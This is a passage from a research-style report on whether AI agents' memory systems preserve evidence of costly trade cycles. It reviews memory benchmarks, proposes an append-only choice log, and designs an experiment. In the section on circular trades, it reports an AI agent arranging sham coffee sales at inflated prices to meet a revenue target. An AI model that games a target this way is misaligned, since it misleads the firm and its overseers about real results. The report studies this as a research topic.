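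LoCoMo's questions are also direct requests for something in memory. The host's offer of 16 March contains no question about the past, so the agent has to realise that the past is relevant. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested this difference with 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. For each preference, they ran two tests in separate sessions. In the Know test, the user asked for the preference directly, e.g. "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the Act test, the user described a situation in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. They then used a judge model to compare the agent's plan with one that the agent's model made without memory, and to decide whether the agent's plan took better account of the allergy.

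The study tested 16 systems, with each preference appearing in three versions: stated outright, mentioned in passing, or only implied. Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation in its context window, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it had the whole conversation and 54.6% when it used Mem0, so a shorter memory can evidently make a preference easier to use.

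Mem0's results for preferences that users stated outright are the closest to a well-kept record of trades. The system recalled 97.7% of these preferences when asked, but failed to act on 28% of those it recalled. Feng and colleagues examined all 722 cases, across the three versions, in which Mem0 passed the Know test and failed the Act test. They gave the model the original piece of conversation and, if that didn't help, the preference in a plain sentence.

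| What fixed the answer | Type of failure | All cases | Stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | Retrieval | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Only the plain sentence | Comprehension | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Neither | Application | 16.2% | 16.5% |

When the information had been stated outright, nearly half the failures were failures of retrieval, even though the agent had answered the direct question using the same store. A hosting agent might likewise answer "which plans have we used?" correctly but fail to retrieve the swap of 2 March when the host offers Alder again.

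In a comprehension failure on trades, the agent would have both records in its context but not connect them. If trades behaved like these preferences, adding a plain sentence such as "this swap returns the site to Alder, which it left two weeks ago after paying $5" would prevent most of the failures. All 722 cases come from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so a current one might need less help. On the other hand, Feng and colleagues put each preference in a single passage with few competing ones, whereas the evidence of a cycle is spread over several records.

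### When old and new preferences compete

Acting on a memory can also be a mistake. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, studied memories that push an agent towards something the user once believed or liked, against the evidence or the user's present wishes. They call this memory-induced sycophancy. Their benchmark has five tasks:

- Answer a factual question although the user once stated a false belief about it.
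- Ignore a preference in a situation it doesn't cover, such as a taste for brevity when writing a detailed team report.
- Follow the evidence when it conflicts with a preference, such as a favorite laptop with worse specifications.
- Follow the newer of two preferences.
- Use a valid preference to personalise advice.

Choosing between an older and a newer preference most resembles the hosting example. The next table shows results for the small model Qwen3-8B with three memory systems, including LightMem, which also stores condensed memories.

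| Memory system | Retrieved | Share of cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Old and new | 98.6% | 24.1% |
| Mem0 | New only | 28.0% | 53.1% |
| Mem0 | Old and new | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| LightMem | Old only | 70.6% | 12.2% |
| LightMem | Old and new | 24.3% | 35.3% |

A-MEM almost always retrieved everything the model needed, but the model still got three-quarters of the answers wrong. With Mem0, accuracy was half as high when the system retrieved the old preference along with the new one, though those may have been harder cases. Across the five tasks, 61% to 62% of the errors with these three systems occurred after the model had received the right memory.

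This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who found that retrieval causes most errors. Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Xiang and colleagues also examined four older benchmarks, including LoCoMo, and found that retrieval failed and the answer was wrong in between 47% and 66% of all cases. Wrong answers after successful retrieval were much rarer. If the answer is a single stored fact, the hard part is finding it. When memories conflict, the model also has to work out what to do with them, as it would with trades that form a cycle.

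Accuracy also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, answered 73% of the questions about changed preferences correctly with A-MEM. When given the full conversation, it scored 78%, while Qwen3-8B scored 28%. The worst results in the table are therefore weak evidence of how a leading model of late 2026 would handle two conflicting entries.

The benchmark rewards a model for following the newer preference and disregarding the older one, which may be part of the evidence for a cycle, so even a perfect score would not show that the model can detect cycles.

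Reminding DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence when it had the full conversation. The same reminder lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points when the model should have used a preference. Asking "Are you sure?" after the model answered lowered its average accuracy by 10 to 28 points with all three memory systems and with the full conversation. A developer who wants the agent to catch loops by reconsidering each purchase should probably give it something specific to check.

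### Changing the history that an agent can see

A record of past events can strongly affect what an agent does next. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested four models in a repeated game. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. The opponent was a program that always defected, so an agent got 1 point per round for defecting and none for cooperating.

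Some agents saw the history of the game in their prompts and others did not. At round 14 of each 20-round game, the researchers either left the history unchanged, removed the opponent's defections, kept only the last three rounds, or kept only the last seven. They also varied whether agents wrote reflections on their play. The experiment produced 3,840 match records.

In the rounds before any cut, agents with the history cooperated 16.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% for agents without it. In the untouched condition, all agents with the history cooperated in the first round, but only 4% cooperated after seeing one defection. They used the record sensibly, since cooperating with this opponent earned nothing.

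The cuts themselves had no clear effect:

| Treatment at round 14 | Change in cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | −5.4 points |
| Opponent's defections removed | −5.1 points |
| Last three rounds kept | −4.4 points |
| Last seven rounds kept | −7.0 points |

Cooperation fell by about as much when the history was left intact as when it was erased, so the decline is weak evidence for Monoli and colleagues' interpretation that agents had settled into defection and that erasing its cause came too late. Among agents that never saw any history, and so had none to erase, cooperation still fell by 0.7 to 6.0 points across the four treatments, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The contrast between agents with and without a history is much stronger evidence that a record changes behaviour.

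Agents that wrote reflections reduced their cooperation by 8.3 points after round 14, compared with 2.7 points for the others. The researchers suggest that an agent's own written reasons stay in the prompt and lead it to keep acting the same way after the original evidence is gone. This is plausible, but the gap was about as large in the untouched condition, where the evidence was still there. If the suggestion is right, a note such as "Alder's outages are the main problem" could still influence a hosting agent after the record it was based on is gone.

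A pattern is also easy to see when an opponent defects every time. It is harder to see in three hosting swaps made for three different reasons, which the agent has to combine before it can learn anything from them.

### Whether a model would notice its own loop

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no test in which a model sees its own past choices and has to find an inconsistency in them. In the published tests of consistency, researchers or outside software detect the inconsistencies. For example, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related stock market events. A program then calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against those answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies between answers to differently framed questions,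 and advises developers to audit a model for these before relying on its preferences.

Andrews describes a forecasting system by Alur and colleagues that comes closer. In it, a supervisor agent reconciles conflicting forecasts of the same event, but these are all estimates of one quantity, and none contains a hidden step in a cycle.

Following a short chain of preferences should not be difficult for a capable model. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on lists of preferences supplied by the researchers. When the list had 150 links, GPT-5.2 scored 100% on chains of length three, 80% on chains of length five and 17% on chains of length nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% at all three lengths. All three models could therefore probably recognise a loop of three swaps if asked about it directly.

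The same study also found that when a list didn't settle a comparison, two models almost never gave the correct reply, which was that they couldn't decide. A model that fills in the missing comparison could report cycles that don't exist, as can a program that relies on a stored ranking.

Newer models can recognise a pointless circular trade when a single message describes the whole trade. *CoffeeBench* (2026) has agents run competing coffee businesses in a simulated economy. In one setting, GPT-6 Astra had a revenue target of $20,000 and proposed that two roasters sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Both would record revenue and end up with as much coffee as they started with. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but declined, on the ground that the revenue would have "no real economic substance". When GPT-6 Astra ran both businesses,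 the two agents carried out such trades.

GPT-6 Astra knew about the loop because it had designed it, and it went ahead because the trade served its target. A hosting agent instructed to fix the site's worst problem each week could also recognise that it was returning to Alder and still pay, because its instruction gives it no reason to count the earlier fees against the move.

Where the software puts the record in the prompt may also affect whether the agent uses it. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded cryptocurrency with real money. After the developers moved a sentence about fees to the first paragraph of the prompt, agents cited fees 74% of the time, with the same model, wording and market. In another case, however, agents that read about a 2.3% fee before reading about the market declined to trade at all.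 A warning about past swaps at the top of every prompt could similarly stop an agent from making a swap worth far more than $5.

### Correcting a loop or explaining it away

A model that notices the loop may still defend it, and some defences are good, such as that the plans or the firm's instructions really changed. Wasson and colleagues point out that choosing differently when the same trade-off recurs does not by itself show that a decision-maker is irrational. Chawla and colleagues go further and suggest that a model's several rankings may be coherent views that different users would endorse. If so, a loop may contain no choice that was wrong by the standard the agent was using at the time.

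The agent could therefore say truthfully that it wanted storage on 2 March, quicker support on 9 March and fewer outages on 16 March. These reasons explain the loop but don't justify paying for it. If fewer outages are worth $5 on 16 March, the agent should be able to say why they weren't a reason to stay on Alder on 2 March. It could answer that the site lost two orders during an outage on 12 March, if that is true. Saying that Alder is more reliable wouldn't be enough, because that was just as true on 2 March. A model that sees only the latest offer and is good at producing plausible reasons will tend to give the second kind of answer, though no experiment has measured how often.

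An agent might also accept the cycle and change nothing. The case against being money-pumped assumes the agent would rather not pay to end up where it started. Most firms would want their agent to avoid this, but that may not be in its instructions.

After admitting the mistake, the agent still doesn't know which choice to change, since reversing any one of the three would break the loop. Refusing the third swap saves $5 but leaves the site on Cedar, which the agent likes less than Alder. It would be better to compare all three plans in one session, with fixed weights for storage, support and outages, and to include the cost of moving. If the model does switch between rankings, it could weigh the same facts differently in another session and choose a different plan. The agent would then have to save its decision, with the reasons and the weights, or it could start the loop again the following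 week.

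## Keeping a full choice log, and testing whether memory preserves cycles

In most of the memories described so far, a model decides what to record about a trade. A choice log is instead an append-only list of choice records kept by ordinary software. The program that carries out a trade adds an entry for it, and nothing rewrites or merges the entries later. Before the next trade, code searches the list for a cycle.

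Agents already use append-only logs for other purposes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes an agent that records how it chose to use its memory for each task and how well that worked. Each record is one line in a single file, which the agent never shortens. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a supervising agent logs every decision on other agents' proposals, including which ones it declined and why.

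### An entry and a warning

Suppose the hosting agent can change plans only through one tool. The tool's entry for 9 March could be this line:

`{"n":2,"date":"2026-03-09","site":"main","took":"cedar","left":"birch","refused":[],"fee_usd":5,"by":"agent-v7","why":"slow support"}`

The agent supplies only the new plan and the reason. The software already has the old plan, the fee, the other offers on the host's price list and the model version, so the agent can't leave them out.

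When the agent requests the swap from Cedar to Alder on 16 March, the code follows the stored links from Cedar to Birch to Alder and finds the loop. Instead of buying, the tool returns a warning:

> This swap returns the site to Alder, which it left on 2 March. The swaps from Alder to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar back to Alder cost $5 each, for a total of $15. The log shows no change to Alder since 2 March. To continue, state what has changed.

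The agent can then cancel or repeat the request with a reason, and the software logs either response. A plain sentence of this kind often helped in Feng and colleagues' preference tests.

The software should write to the log before it pays, because a crash between the payment and the entry would lose a link. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes writing one record before any payment and another after it. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no official status. The software in *More Memory, Worse Agents* skips damaged lines and logs a warning, but software that keeps a choice log should also warn the agent, since the missing line may contain the link that completes a loop.

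If the agent buys quantities instead of named plans, the log must also include each day's full price list, and the code must check each possible loop in both directions. In a three-purchase example by Kader, the order 1, 2, 3 gives a money pump index of 20%, while the reverse order gives no violation.

### What a year of entries costs

Three choices a day produce 1,095 entries in a year. At 60 tokens each, that is 65,700 tokens, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte of text. If each entry also listed five refused offers with their prices, at 12 tokens per offer, the total would double to about 131,000 tokens.

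Loading the whole log before every choice would be wasteful. The last choice of the year would begin with almost 66,000 tokens of old trades, and the model would process about 36 million tokens of them over the year. If code checks the log instead, it adds only the warning to the context window, in under 100 tokens, and only when there is a loop. The closest existing software, PrefGraph, checked 150 small sets of choices in an average of 3.3 milliseconds each.

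Some evidence counts against memories that only grow. In *FM-Bench*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each manage a simulated football club for 20 years, with a notebook as their only way to pass on plans and reasons. Some notebooks failed because the model only added to them, and others because it rewrote the plan every season. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Heuristics*, likewise warn that storing everything fills later searches with irrelevant text. Both objections apply to text that a model has to read or search, whereas code can search a choice log and skip irrelevant entries. Sun and colleagues also point out that the harm from deleting something too early may appear only much later, when nobody can undo it. Their framework is theoretical and they report no experiments, but deleting the record of a swap that seems finished on 2 March fits their description well.

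### Which fields existing records keep

Several systems record what agents buy or decide. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed digital permissions called mandates. Its *Checkout Mandate* covers the items and its *Payment Mandate* covers the payment. Operad's *Decisions* documents a commercial logging product, and *Crate agent_decision_log* documents a small software library. The table shows what each records about a choice.

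| Record | Option taken | Options turned down | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Item ID and title | No field | Item price and total |
| Sharif | Only a hash of the tool call | An optional count | An optional cost estimate |
| Operad | Selected action | Each one, with the reason | Not among the listed fields |
| agent-decision-log | Chosen option | All options considered | Not among the listed fields |
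| PrefGraph | Chosen option | The rest of the menu | No field |

The payment records include prices but omit the alternatives, and the decision logs do the reverse. A developer could record both by adding the fee to the extra data that agent-decision-log accepts with each entry.

AP2 records clearly who made the choice. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the final purchase. Otherwise, the agent signs the purchase with its own key, and the user has approved only a set of limits, which may include a list of acceptable items. If the firm accepts either Birch or Cedar and the agent buys Cedar, the list suggests that the agent preferred Cedar, but the host may not have offered Birch. The plan the site is leaving has no field at all.

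One of AP2's limits is a budget, which requires software to keep a running total of past payments. A $10 budget would block the third swap in the example, but it would also block a third swap that was worth the money. Developers can define new limits, so one could forbid paying to return to an old plan. But under AP2 the merchant checks the limits on items, and the merchant here is the host, which earns $5 from each swap. The company that supplies the payment details sees the amount and the payee but not the names of the plans. The firm's own software is therefore better placed to check this limit. AP2 also does not specify how long anyone must keep the mandates.

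Two related systems also focus on the purchase itself. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires the checkout mandate to contain the full checkout. Mastercard is working with Google on Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an agent to do.

Sharif's format protects privacy by storing a hash, a fixed-length code computed from a text, in place of the details of each tool call. The codes for Alder, Birch and Cedar look unrelated, so a program can't draw links from them alone. Sharif allows operators to keep the original details in a separate, linked system, which could be a choice log. Each record also contains a hash of the one before it, which reveals tampering, but every session starts a new chain. Someone could therefore delete the whole session of 2 March without breaking the chains of the other two. Storing a final hash of each session elsewhere, as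 Sharif recommends, would expose the deletion.

In *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, another individual draft, B (2026) observes that systems keep what happened and "very few keep what was refused", and proposes creating a signed record whenever a system grants or denies an agent permission to act. These records would still miss the free move to Cedar that the agent declined in February, because an agent never asks permission for something it doesn't want.

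### Difficulties for a choice log

When a seller has a catalogue, the easiest problem to fix is one option appearing under different names, because the tool can accept only the seller's own item IDs, which AP2 also uses. These IDs don't help when two sellers offer the same product or when the options have no catalogue. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a research agent that logs every idea it tried in each round, including failures. A model reads each idea's code and describes the mechanism in at most twelve words. This records what the agent built rather than what it proposed, but the model could describe the same idea differently a month later.

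An agent may also make choices outside the tool, for example by emailing the host to ask for Birch. The firm can prevent most of these by letting the agent pay only through the tool, and it can compare the log with the host's invoices every month. A choice without a payment, such as which supplier to recommend in a report, leaves no invoice. The firm could use a model to extract such choices from the text afterwards, but it should mark them in the log as less reliable.

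To record refused offers, the software can save the price list each time the agent opens it, even if the agent buys nothing. The entry shows what was available, but not what the agent considered. An agent that opens a list of 50 plans and reads about three of them has not really rejected the other 47. If the code draws a link to every plan on the list, as PrefGraph does, it will find loops that mean little. The log could instead link only to plans whose details the agent opened. Offers that reach the agent by email would still be missing unless the software also reads its mail.

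False alarms are unavoidable, because returning to an old option is sometimes sensible. A shop might move to a larger plan every November and back every January, and the software would flag the swap every year. It should warn the agent rather than block the swap, and let the user approve a regular exception. It can check the host's catalogue for changes in price or features and mention them in the warning. It can't check whether the shop's needs have changed, and an agent could make up a reason to go ahead, but the log preserves that reason for someone to check. Some loops are also deliberate, like the circular coffee sales in *CoffeeBench*. The full records of agents' actions in *CoffeeBench* are public, so developers could use them to test whether their code finds real circular trades.

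A log cannot fully honour a deletion and still detect every cycle. If a user asks to remove the trade of 2 March, the software can leave what Sharif calls a tombstone, an entry with the original number and date but no content. On 16 March the code would no longer find a path to Alder, though it could warn that the series has a gap. Keeping a hash of the plan's name would let the code recognise Alder, but anyone with the host's list of plans could compute the same hashes and recover the name. Keeping the conclusion "Cedar above Alder" would preserve part of what the user wanted deleted. A user who deletes a trade therefore has to accept that the agent may repeat it.

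### Benchmarks that come close

As of December 2026, we had found no published benchmark that plants a cycle of trades across sessions and measures whether memory preserves it. *Harness the Memory* (2026) classifies existing memory benchmarks by the abilities they test, such as replacing an old fact, resolving a conflict or learning from past failures. Its categories don't include finding an inconsistency among an agent's own choices.

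*FM-Bench* has most of the parts needed for this test. Each of its 340 to 400 decision points opens a fresh conversation, and the agent buys and sells players and can look up past transfers. A separate audit log, hidden from the agent, records every action. Researchers could search that log for players whom a club sold and later bought back at a higher price, though many of these repurchases would be reasonable because players improve and age. The software also shows each agent its last ten actions, so short cycles might be visible without any notes. The benchmark's results suggest caution about treating refusals as evidence, because no model had learned the market's hidden prices after hundreds of rejected bids.

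*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 161 tasks spread over several sessions, with actions such as orders and reservations. One of its three scores compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Unless the database included the firm's money, that score could miss a completed loop, because the site is on Alder after three swaps just as it would be after none. The agents' main fault was to treat old history as current and skip the calls that would have checked it. A hosting agent with this fault might refuse to return to Alder because of outages that the host has since fixed.

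*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests payment decisions with small budgets and simulated sellers, but reports only one scored run per task and configuration. In LiveMACEBench, the trading test by Zhao and colleagues, the agents with notes swapped places 19 times over the month in the ranking by returns, but only five times in the ranking by how well they used their notes. The money an agent ends up with is a noisy measure of its memory, so a test of cycles should score each step separately.

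### A proposed experiment

Nobody has run the design proposed here. Each test history would have 12 sessions of about 20,000 tokens, mostly unrelated work such as reading server logs and answering support emails. One to four of the first 11 sessions would contain a paid swap. In the last session, the host would offer a swap that completes a loop of two to five trades. The full history would be about 240,000 tokens, enough to trigger compaction at Anthropic's default setting.

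Researchers would record the first 11 sessions once, have every memory design process that recording, and run only the last session live. *VitaBench* (2026) similarly compares different ways of storing the same information, using the same later interactions for each. The method is less natural for self-written notes, because the model would write them from a recording of the work instead of while doing it.

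The agent's standing instructions would include the rule "do not pay to return to a plan we have left unless the plan or our needs have changed". Without it, the agent could treat the earlier fees as sunk costs. Some runs should omit the rule to test whether the agent mentions the loop unprompted.

Each history with a loop would have a loop-free twin that differs in one name. If the original history begins with a swap from Alder to Birch, the twin begins with a swap from Dogwood to Birch. The offer of Alder in the last session is worded identically in both, but the agent should accept it only in the twin. Other histories would include a real improvement to Alder after the site left it, so that returning to it is correct.

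In a single series of swaps, the first record alone can reveal a return to the starting option. A quarter of the loops should therefore consist of separate choices for different new websites, so that the agent needs every link to detect the cycle. These loops involve no paid return, so they would count towards every score except refusal.

The experiment would compare seven set-ups:

- no memory
- a running summary
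- a fact store that overwrites old facts
- a fact store that only adds facts
- notes that the agent writes itself
- a full choice log in the context window
- a choice log that code checks before each trade

The scores follow the evidence from storage to decision:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Link survival | Share of earlier choices for which the memory still shows both options and which one the agent took |
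| Loop survival | Share of loops for which every earlier link survives |
| Retrieval | Among surviving loops, the share for which all links reach the context window |
| Detection | Among retrieved loops, the share that the agent points out before it decides |
| Refusal | Share of losing swaps that the agent declines |
| False alarms | Share of loop-free histories in which the agent reports a loop or declines the swap |

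For the code-checked log, a warning that lists every link would count as retrieval.

False alarms matter because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score for refusal. Memory can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to loops. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared agents with people in psychological tasks and found that memory made the agents more likely than people to repeat earlier decisions.

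Fifty loops of each length would give 200 in total, so a survival rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points overall and 14 points for a single length. Each live session should run several times because results can vary between attempts. In *MOMENTO*, the best model overall completed 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 48% in all three.

### How to read the results

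Researchers should fix the thresholds in advance. A memory could count as preserving the evidence if at least 90% of loops survive at every length. To meet that threshold for loops of five, which have four earlier links, the memory would have to keep each link about 97.4% of the time, if losses are independent. If fewer than half of the loops of five survived, the memory would not be preserving the evidence of longer cycles. Results in between would show partial preservation, and the link scores would show how quickly preservation declines as loops get longer.

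Refusal shows whether the agent benefits from what survives:

| Loop survival | Refusal of losing swaps | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Close to the full log | The memory preserves the evidence and the agent uses it |
| High | Close to no memory | The evidence survives, but the agent doesn't find or use it |
| Low | Close to no memory | The memory loses the evidence |
| Low | Close to the full log | The first swap's record may have been enough, or the agent may refuse too often |

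These comparisons work only if agents with the full log refuse the third swap clearly more often than agents with no memory. If agents with the full log still buy it, the refusal scores reflect their reasoning more than their memory. If agents with no memory often refuse it, something in the offer probably makes the swap look like a bad deal, and the researchers should rewrite the offer before testing anything else.
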